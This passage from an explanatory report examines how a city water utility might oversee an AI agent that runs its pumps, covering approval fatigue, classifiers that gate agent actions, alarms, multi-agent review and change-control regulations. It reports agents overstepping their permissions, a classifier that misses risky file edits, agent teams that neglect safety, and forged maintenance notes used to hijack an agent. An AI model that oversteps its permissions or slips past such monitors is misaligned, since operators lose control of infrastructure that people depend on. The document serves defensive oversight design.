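Field evidence points the same way but is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people over seven months. These reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they had no measure of code quality. If the agents improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment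 less.

Some people avoid approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and counted human approval as a factor in 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval has become a formality, the agent is in effect acting alone, whatever its settings. The paper recommends checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends planting wrong proposals that are blocked from taking effect. The water utility could plant one a week and find out within a few months whether its reviewers catch them.

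### Asking less often

The alternative is to ask for approval only when a change is unusual or hard to undo. If 10 of the 200 daily changes meet that description, the operator gets a request every 2.4 hours and can spend 15 minutes on it. The other 190 go ahead without approval, so the result depends on sorting them correctly:

share of harmful changes stopped = share sent to a person × share of those that the person refuses

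Suppose the agent proposes 73 harmful changes a year, or one in every 1,000 changes. If a tired operator reviews every change and refuses 10% of the harmful ones, about 66 get through. If the sorting instead sends 90% of the harmful changes to an operator who has time to study them and refuses 75% of those, about 24 get through. With these refusal rates, selective approval stops more harmful changes as long as the sorting sends the operator more than about 13% of them. But if operators could stay alert enough to refuse 70% of harmful changes while reviewing everything, the sorting would have to send them more than about 93% for selective approval to do better. The case for asking less often therefore depends on how much operators' attention suffers when they are asked constantly.

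ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. At the utility, every movement of a main valve might need approval, and so might any pump change when a tank is less than half full. A list of commands that need approval would not be enough for the second case, because the same pump change is harmless when the tank is full.

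Sorting one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains. The water utility could reduce this problem by adding up recent changes and asking for approval when together they would lower a tank by, say, ten percentage points.

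Software can do some of the sorting of which actions an agent may take. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. The coding agent may always read and search files, and it may edit files inside the project because users can review those edits through version control. A separate AI model, the classifier, checks nearly everything else. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent.

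The exempt tiers can be a weakness too. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test of 128 ambiguous scenarios in which the system missed 81% of risky actions, many of them file edits that bypassed the classifier. A utility could make a similar mistake by exempting changes to the demand forecast because the forecast itself moves no equipment, even though a pump controller follows it.

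Someone should therefore check the changes that the sorting lets through. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes keeping every automatically handled case for audit and having people review a sample. If the utility's engineers examined five of the 190 routine changes a day, they would soon notice a mistake that affected one change in 20, but they would need an average of 200 days to find one that affected one in 1,000.

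The utility could also have the agent submit whole plans for approval. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. People may reject a plan because they want something else, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they catch more dangers. But an operator can judge a night's pumping more easily from one schedule with predicted tank levels than from 60 separate speed changes. The agent could then act alone while it kept to the approved schedule, and ask again before departing from it.

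### Alarms, takeover and lost skill

Operators rely on readings and alarms to monitor changes that an agent makes without human approval. People tend to watch a machine less closely when it has been working well. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored for engine faults. Participants noticed about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied.

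More alarms don't necessarily help. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of the water agent's harmful changes and 2% of its good ones. If one change in 1,000 is harmful, operators get four false alarms a day and a true one about every five days. An operator who assumed that every alarm was false would be right 95% of the time. CISA and its partners list false alarms among the risks of AI in operational technology because they distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. They ask sites to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems.

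Alarms can also arrive too fast to read. In the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the Health and Safety Executive's investigation.

An operator who notices a problem still has to take control. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* separates the time to acknowledge a handover from the time to competent control, which matters more. Eriksson and Stanton measured takeovers by 26 drivers in a simulator in 2017. With no urgency and nothing else to do, the drivers typically resumed control of an automated car in under five seconds, but the slowest takeover took nearly 26 seconds. A driver can see the road, but a water operator has to find out which pumps are running, what the agent was trying to do and where the tank levels are heading. The utility can measure the time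 to competent control in drills, and should plan for its slower operators.

The evidence that automation erodes people's skills is mixed. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but without the usual automation many had trouble keeping track of their position or recognising a failed instrument. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics found that doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. Both results suggest that a utility should test whether operators can still diagnose a problem, as well as whether they remember how to start a pump.

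### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. The table lists its main premises.

| Premise | Evidence in the paper | What remains uncertain |
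|---|---|---|
| Users must pursue their own goal while also checking the agent | Product documentation and reports of approval fatigue | Whether this applies to control-room staff whose main job is supervision |
| Agents produce more material than people can follow | Research on the plans, tool calls and reasoning that users have to review | Whether a better display would solve much of the problem |
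| Judging that material takes great mental effort | Research on attention and on developers who supervise coding agents | How demanding a few slow decisions a day would be |
| People under strain accept suggestions too readily | Studies of bias towards automated advice and towards the first answer seen | How strong the effect is in trained operators |
| Long use of AI weakens critical thinking and expertise | Studies of lost skills, including one of brain activity during essay writing | Whether supervision causes the loss |
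| Training on careless approvals can make agents worse | Evidence that people prefer AI systems that flatter them | Whether this feedback loop occurs in practice |

The premises about workload and bias have good support, which the approval experiments strengthen. The inference from these premises to "oversight degrades the overseer" is weaker. People who write essays with a language model are handing over the work rather than supervising an agent, so their loss of skill may come from lack of practice. If so, an operator who supervises the agent most days but regularly runs the network by hand might keep the necessary skill.

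This also bears on an apparent conflict with CISA and its partners, who say human oversight helps keep people trained. Deciding how to refill a tank gives operators practice that clicking "yes" 67 times a shift probably doesn't. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own decision before they see the agent's. An operator could write a pumping plan twice a week and then compare it with the agent's, which would provide practice and reveal disagreements. Mitchell and colleagues also propose planted errors, breaks, rotation and regular work without AI, but they don't test these measures together.

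The potential feedback loop would occur only if an AI company trained a model on approvals from people who no longer check properly, and the model learned from them to produce confident, easily skimmed plans. A utility could guard against this by refusing to let its vendor treat an approval as proof that a decision was good.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This is a fair reason to act now, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail in a job with stable procedures and regular training.

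### Where automatic protection does better

Human approval doesn't work when there is no time for it, as in the 84 seconds before the Spanish grid collapsed in 2025. In the grid assistant that Mylonas and colleagues tested, automatic checks took only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

Automatic checks can also be more accurate than human reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, testers saw 1,053 dangerous commands and refused 143, while the classifier blocked 937. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. The commands were clearly dangerous, though, and an automatic check is most useful when the danger is easy to recognise. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

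People are better placed than software to notice when a proposal is valid but isn't what the user wanted. In the tests by Mylonas and colleagues, 3 of 60 proposals that needed approval covered the failure of one power line when the user had asked about two. The software correctly held them for approval, but it had no rule for spotting the missing line. Test software played the operator, so the experiment can't show whether a human operator would have noticed. Mylonas and colleagues plan to study that next.

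### Agents that check other agents

A utility might have a second agent check the first, since an AI reviewer doesn't get tired after 50 prompts. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Whether adding agents improves safety depends on how they divide the work.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. A single agent wrote the whole program, while a team had a manager and eight programmers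 who each wrote one part.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A utility therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of its model working alone or from the team's results on another task.

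Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix a danger they found outside their own part. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This explanation was much weaker for the news task.

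The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. On the sepsis task, this raised the safety score by about 32 points compared with an ordinary team. The study covers only Claude models and no physical equipment. It also measures teams against a single agent, so a team that matches the single agent isn't necessarily safe enough to run a water network.

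Suppose the utility had separate agents for pumps, valves and electricity costs. Each could do its job correctly while the reserve for fighting fires ran down. A safety agent would need to monitor that reserve and be able to stop the others. The utility might prefer to give it only a veto, because an agent that can change every setting is itself dangerous, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

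Anthropic's classifier is a narrower reviewer with one job and the power to block an action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person. At the water utility, that person should be a named operator on each shift with the authority to stop the agent, since people also leave problems to one another when nobody is clearly in charge.

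## Deciding which changes need new tests and permission

An operator with the authority to stop the water agent relies on knowing how it usually behaves. That knowledge and the agent's test results can both go out of date overnight if someone changes its model. Change control is meant to prevent this from happening unnoticed, through rules for which changes need new tests and who must approve them. Power stations and chemical plants have had such rules for decades, but the rules for an agent have to cover more, because one sentence of plain English in a prompt can change how it runs the pumps.

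### A record of what is running

The water utility first needs a list of everything that affects the agent's behaviour. Lonkar describes an agent's configuration as six parts: the model, the prompt and policies, the lasting memory, the tools, the logic that connects the steps, and the constraints on the agent. The utility would add the data feeds and their units, the software on the controllers that receive the agent's commands, and settings that look minor, such as how much randomness the model uses.

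The list is more useful if software enforces it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. The program around the model can compare each component's hash with the approved one and block the agent from starting if they differ. If an engineer edited the prompt without approval, the conventional controllers would run the pumps instead, which is inconvenient but safe. The utility should also lock the version of each component so that updates don't install automatically.

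When someone proposes a change, an engineer writes down what it could affect, which earlier test results it puts in doubt, and how to undo it. This assessment determines which tests to run. But engineers can easily spoil a test by using its results to revise the agent. Suppose an agent with a new prompt fails 3 of 50 simulated heatwaves, an engineer adds a sentence about those three to the prompt, and the agent then passes all 50. Because the engineer used those heatwaves to revise the prompt, Lonkar's audit would need new ones.

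Tests leave some risk, and whoever approves the change accepts that risk on behalf of the city. The record should therefore name that person and give their reason. It might state that on 3 March the head of operations accepted version 14 for night pumping at two stations, knowing that no test had covered demand above 380 cubic metres an hour. It might also state that the acceptance lapses on 1 June, so that someone has to review the decision before the hot weather. The person who accepts the risk should be responsible for the water supply, which rules out the vendor and probably the team that has to meet the energy-saving target.

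### When the supplier changes the model

Hashes don't help with a hosted model, which runs on the AI company's computers, because the utility has no file to check. The utility sends data over the internet and gets a reply, and the AI company decides what produces the reply.

AI companies commonly offer a model under both a general name, which points to the newest version, and a dated name, which points to one particular version. Using the dated name takes a minute and prevents the most obvious surprise, a switch to a new version without the operator choosing it.

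Staying on a fixed model version doesn't prevent every change in behavior, because the provider still controls the computers, the software that runs the model and any filters around it. In September 2025, Anthropic described three infrastructure faults that had made Claude's answers worse over several weeks. In the worst hour, one of the faults affected 16% of requests to one model. The model itself hadn't changed, so staying on a fixed version would not have prevented the problem.

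Dated versions also come to an end. AI companies retire old models, typically with some months' notice. If the utility needs 12 months to take a new model through a summer and a winter in shadow mode, and the company gives six months' notice, the utility will have to choose between a model it has not finished testing and no agent at all. A contract that avoids this would satisfy:

notice of retirement ≥ time to test the replacement + time to correct what the tests find

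One city's water utility has little bargaining power with a large AI company. A vendor that sells agents to a hundred utilities may have more, and the utilities could act together to insist on the term.

The other option is an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published. The utility can run it on its own computers, where nobody else can change or retire it. But the utility then has to buy the hardware, find people who can maintain it, and deal with security flaws itself. It may also have to accept a less capable model.

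A utility that stays with a hosted model can at least check for changes by giving the agent the same 300 recorded situations every night and comparing its choices with the approved ones. If a silently replaced model would choose differently in 1% of situations, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 shows it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But an unchanged model also sometimes makes different choices in the same situation. If it does so in 1% of situations, 300 situations produce about three differences on an ordinary night and about six after the change, an increase that is hard to distinguish from chance. With 3,000 situations, the counts are about 30 and 60, which makes the change obvious.

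Once the utility learns of a change it did not approve, it should treat the agent as a new release and withdraw the agent's authority to act until the assessment is done. This will sometimes be an overreaction to a harmless update, but if the fallback works, the utility loses only a few nights of cheaper pumping.

### Four existing rules

Regulators have to decide which changes to a licensed plant or product need their approval. They would never finish if they had to approve every change, but the licence would soon be out of date if no change needed approval. Rules for nuclear plants, medical devices, power grids and AI systems handle this differently.

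The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, is the oldest. Its text as of July 2026 appears under *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online copy of federal regulations. Every plant has a safety analysis report that describes its equipment, its procedures and the accidents its designers considered. The plant's owner may change what the report describes without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change leaves the licence's technical specifications the same and meets none of eight criteria.

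Four of the criteria require the owner to get a licence amendment if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident described in the report, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two more apply if the change could create a different type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. The last two protect the limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material and the calculation methods used in the safety analysis.

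Owners make this judgement themselves, but they must write down their reasons, send the NRC a summary at least every two years and keep the records of changes to the facility until the licence ends. If an amendment is needed, the NRC must be "particularly sensitive" to requests with irreversible consequences, according to the eCFR.

The rule doesn't mention AI, but it would cover an agent that changed how a plant controls equipment described in its safety report. Many such agents would probably meet the novelty criteria. A conventional pump controller usually fails by stopping or sticking, whereas an agent can pump steadily towards the wrong tank level for hours, which is a different result even if it happens less often. The criteria about size are harder to apply because an owner would need to know how often a new model goes wrong, and a short trial without failures can't establish that.

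The NRC is trying to loosen the rule. On 1 July 2026 it proposed letting owners use risk calculations, such as the frequency of core damage, to show that an increase is minimal. POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that owners could also change some methods of analysis without approval if they used an NRC-approved programme to check them. Comments closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), and the NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. The first major reactor rule the NRC finalised under the same executive order was a different one, as gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) reported in late October, so the eight criteria still applied then.

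Medical device regulation has the rule that best fits frequently updated software. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) allows the maker of an AI-enabled device to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, their likely impact, and the methods for developing, validating and installing them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new submission each time. The guidance also explains when a modification still needs one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

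This kind of guidance is not binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, quoting the FDA. But in 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve such plans, and a maker that goes beyond its plan must seek new permission for the change.

A plan for the water agent might have the vendor retrain the demand forecast every January on the past year's readings and install it only if its average error on the ten hottest days on record is below 6%. Everyone knows in advance what will change and how it could go wrong. But the vendor can't describe how next year's language model will differ from this year's, so a plan that allowed "model upgrades" would approve them without anyone knowing what would change.

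The cybersecurity standard CIP-010 is mandatory for US companies that run the more important computer systems of the high-voltage grid. Under the current version, they must keep a baseline record of operating systems, installed software, network ports and security patches, and authorise any departure from it. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), the final draft of the next version, replaces the baseline with a broader rule. Companies will have to authorise any change that alters how electronic security controls behave, and verify afterwards that the controls still work. For the highest-impact systems, they will also have to test the change beforehand and document how the test environment differs from the real one.

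The US energy regulator approved the new version on 19 March 2026 as one of eleven revised standards, and it takes effect in 2028 (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions*, 2026). The main purpose is to let grid companies use virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several virtual computers (FERC, 2026).

Installing or updating an agent on one of these systems could require authorisation, because the draft lists software updates among the changes that may alter a security control. But the company only has to check that its passwords, firewalls and logs still work, not whether the agent still makes good decisions. A new prompt that led the agent to run power lines closer to their limits might need no authorisation. A hosted model might also need none, since nobody installs anything on the company's machines, although Morgan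 Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) warns that cloud services may widen companies' duties to manage supply-chain risk.

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws written for AI in general. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The provider has to assess such a system before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial modifications. This is close to the FDA's approach, except that providers of infrastructure systems carry out the assessment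 themselves.

An organisation that uses a high-risk system may also take on the provider's duties if it makes a substantial modification, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A European utility that bought an agent to schedule pumps and then gave it control of the chlorine might have to do the whole assessment. What counts as "substantial" is still unsettled. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was developing guidelines on it in June 2026.

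These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). For systems that public authorities use, Cooley gives 2 August 2030. The original Act set that date for public authorities' older systems, so it may not cover a new agent at a city-owned utility. A system already on the market before its deadline is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. This gives vendors a reason to sell early and then avoid significant design changes, which may not be good for safety.

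It is unclear whether the water agent would count as high-risk. The amendment narrows the meaning of "safety component", so that AI that only optimises performance is not automatically included if its failure endangers nobody. The water agent optimises electricity costs, but its failure could leave firefighters without water. However, a recital of the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. This description fits a pressure alarm better than an agent that runs the pumps.

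| Rule | Whom it binds | Changes that need a fresh decision | Does it reach AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Holders of US nuclear plant licences | Those that raise risk more than minimally, create a new kind of failure, or alter barrier limits or methods of analysis | Yes, if the agent affects equipment or procedures in the safety report |
| FDA change control plans | Nobody through the guidance itself; makers of AI medical devices can opt in | Those outside the approved plan that would normally need a submission | Only inside medical devices |
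| NERC CIP-010 | US companies with important high-voltage grid systems | Departures from the baseline now; from 2028, changes to how security controls behave | Yes as software, but not the quality of its decisions |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of AI systems in the EU | Unplanned changes that affect compliance, and changes of purpose | Yes, if the agent is a safety component, from 2 December 2027 |

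An American water utility falls outside all four. Its change control would depend on its own rules, its contracts and whatever its state requires.

### What NIST and Carnegie are working towards

Some shared guidance may be coming. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and in April 2026 it began work on a version for critical infrastructure. The concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), describes a version that would cover office IT and operational technology and help operators tell suppliers what they require. It also mentions AI bills of materials, which are inventories much like the configuration record above, and monitoring for conditions outside the range for which the system was verified.

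NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* is at an early stage. NIST has released a concept note and is inviting people to join a group that will comment on drafts. The note has no rule on which changes to an agent need new tests. In it, NIST asks operators for examples of gaps in existing guidance, and the lack of such a rule seems a good one to submit.

The Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, published its proposals on 3 December 2026. Pendleton and colleagues address them to federal and state governments, companies and other organisations, none of which has to follow them. They want resilience measures in place now, during the AI build-up, because reversing course later may be prohibitively expensive. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

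Before buying an agent, a utility can ask for a contract that includes dated versions, a year's notice and a working fallback, and decline to buy if the vendor refuses. Five years later, when the night shift is gone and the old controllers are no longer maintained, the utility will probably accept whatever the vendor offers.

### The cost of waiting

A known flaw stays unpatched while its fix is tested and approved. This is a serious objection to slow approval, and AI has made it more serious by also helping attackers.

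*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems such as water treatment software. Three models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's supervision, succeeded in 36.2%. The models received information about the targets and only had to plan, so these percentages are not success rates for real attacks. Frenos sells protection against such attacks, and its chief technology officer said that a more capable set-up around the models could have improved their results.

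Others in the industry make stronger claims. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, warns that attackers already use AI to find flaws and target industrial controllers too quickly for traditional defences to keep up. In POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), the equipment maker Siemens Energy puts the time AI needs to exploit a vulnerability at 15 minutes. If that is typical, a one-day approval takes 96 times as long as the exploit, and cutting it to half a day doesn't help much.

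Hurrying is also risky. Sabin notes that testing and upgrading industrial systems can disrupt services, and that many operators are short of staff and money. The CrowdStrike file that crashed millions of office computers in July 2024 was a security update that the company had sent to everyone at once.

How long to test a security fix therefore depends on both dangers. Roughly, more testing is worthwhile while:

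daily chance of attack × days of delay × harm from an attack < chance that the test stops a bad fix × harm from a bad fix

Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of using a flaw in the water agent, and there is a 4% chance that the fix is harmful and a proper test would catch it. If an attack and a bad fix would do equal harm, the utility should test for up to four days. If the attack would be ten times worse, the limit falls to about ten hours. If nobody outside the building can reach the flawed computer and the daily chance of attack is only 0.01%, the limit for equal harm rises to 400 days. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but the range suggests that a single waiting period for all security fixes would be wrong for most of them.

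Delaying a release also delays its improvements. If the current agent makes one harmful change in 10,000 and a new version would make one in 100,000, waiting a year to release it would expose the city to between six and seven more harmful changes. But the utility doesn't know the new version is safer until it has done much of the testing. A version that looked just as promising could be ten times worse than the current agent, and would cause about 73 harmful changes in the same year.

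Approvers also have a personal reason to be slow. If the head of operations signs for a change that floods a street, everyone will know who approved it, but hardly anyone will notice the floods that a rejected change would have prevented. The record of accepted risk should therefore include refusals and delays, along with the known flaws they leave unfixed.

### A fast route for narrow fixes

A two-speed rule is meant to address the objection. Narrow security fixes go through a fast route that the utility has prepared in advance, and any change to the agent's behaviour or authority goes through a slower one.

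CIP-010 already allows a grid company to skip the test that normally comes before a change to its most important systems during a "CIP Exceptional Circumstance", such as a natural disaster or a cyber incident that needs emergency help. The company still has to authorise the change and check the security controls afterwards. The standard also accepts records that authorise a system to make changes automatically, so a company can approve a process once and let it run.

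The water utility would decide in advance who can approve a fix at three in the morning, which station gets it first and how to reverse it. The fix may repair only the flaw, leaving the model, prompt, tools and permissions unchanged. Before installing it, the utility tests the updated agent on 30,000 recorded situations, which takes about 50 minutes on 100 computers at ten seconds per situation. If the agent's choices differ from the approved ones more often than they normally vary between repeated runs, the fix moves to the slow route. Within a week, someone who did not approve the fix reviews it.

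This would work for a flaw in the software that encrypts the agent's commands, but much less well for a flaw in the model. Suppose the AI company finds that attackers can use forged maintenance notes to take control of the agent, and retrains the model to follow instructions in documents less readily. The security fix is urgent, but it may also lead the agent to ignore a real note about a valve that is out for repair. The retraining fixes the flaw by changing the agent's behaviour, so no test can classify it as only a security fix or only a behaviour change.

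Vendors also tend to bundle changes, so an update that closes a security hole may come with a new forecasting tool that the utility can't leave out. Teams will also want to use the fast route for other changes. A team that has waited two months for approval of a better prompt may claim that the old one was a security risk. The utility could count how many changes take the fast route and how many of those a later review would have sent to the slow one. If the second number keeps rising, the definition of what qualifies for the fast route has become too loose.

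A fix to the runtime gate or the fallback may remove the protection that made the agent's behaviour tolerable, even if the behaviour itself doesn't change. These fixes should take the slow route unless the flaw is already doing harm. A fast fix that reaches many utilities in the same hour can also disable them all at once. Even an urgent fix can usually go to one pumping station at one utility an hour before the rest.

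If a fix fits neither route, the utility can switch the agent off and run the city on the conventional controllers while the slow tests continue, an option that most owners of flawed software lack. The city pays a little more for electricity in the meantime. Reducing an agent's authority should never need advance approval, and an operator can do it well within a day, perhaps even within Siemens Energy's 15 minutes.

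This greatly weakens the objection to slow approval, at least for agents that mainly save money. It doesn't help if the flaw is in something the fallback also uses, such as the supervisory software, and it would be a poor answer for an agent that defends the network against attacks. It also assumes that the utility has kept its fallback working.

### Six changes to the water agent

The table applies the two-speed rule to six changes, five of which came up when the water agent first appeared. The tests and periods are illustrative.

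| Change | What it could affect | Tests before live use | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch to the software that encrypts commands | The connection to the pumps, and probably nothing else | Replay of recorded situations and one cut-connection test, then an hour at one station | The engineer on call, with a review within a week |
| Demand forecast retrained on last year's data | How much water the agent expects people to use | The ten hottest and ten coldest days on record, with errors inside the agreed limit | Nobody new, if the change stays within an approved plan |
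| Weather feed switches from millimetres to inches | Every schedule that depends on rain | A year of old data through the new conversion, with the agent off the feed until it passes | The engineer responsible for data and the operator on shift |
| A sentence in the prompt asking for lower energy bills | Any decision the agent makes | Replay, simulated emergencies in the digital twin, then a month in shadow mode | The head of operations |
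| Permission to run one more pumping station | How much harm the agent can do, and how the stations affect each other | Both stations together in the twin, three months of action after approval, and a takeover drill | The head of operations and an independent safety engineer |
| A new model from the AI company | Everything | The full sequence of stages, including a summer and a winter in shadow mode | The head of operations and the safety engineer, with a written acceptance of the remaining risk |

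The amount of code in a change is a poor guide to its place in the table. The security patch may alter thousands of lines and go live within two hours, while the dozen-word sentence about energy bills must wait at least a month. That sentence pushes the agent towards the low tank levels where mistakes do the most damage. It looks harmless because people reading it will assume that the tank limits still come first, but the agent might not interpret it that way.

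A change to the weather feed is the most likely to arrive without anyone asking for approval. If the feed switched from millimetres to inches, it would report 25 millimetres of rain as about 1, and an agent still expecting millimetres would take a very wet day for a nearly dry one. A range check would not catch this, because one millimetre is an ordinary amount of rain. Comparing the feed with a second weather source would catch it.

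The utility should also avoid making two of these changes at once. If it installs a new model in the same week that it adds a pumping station, and the pressure drops, engineers won't know which change to reverse. The utility can't test every new model in turn, though, because testing one takes a year and the AI company may release several in that time. It can skip two or three models, keep its current one for as long as the contract allows, and start testing a replacement early enough to finish before the current model becomes unavailable.
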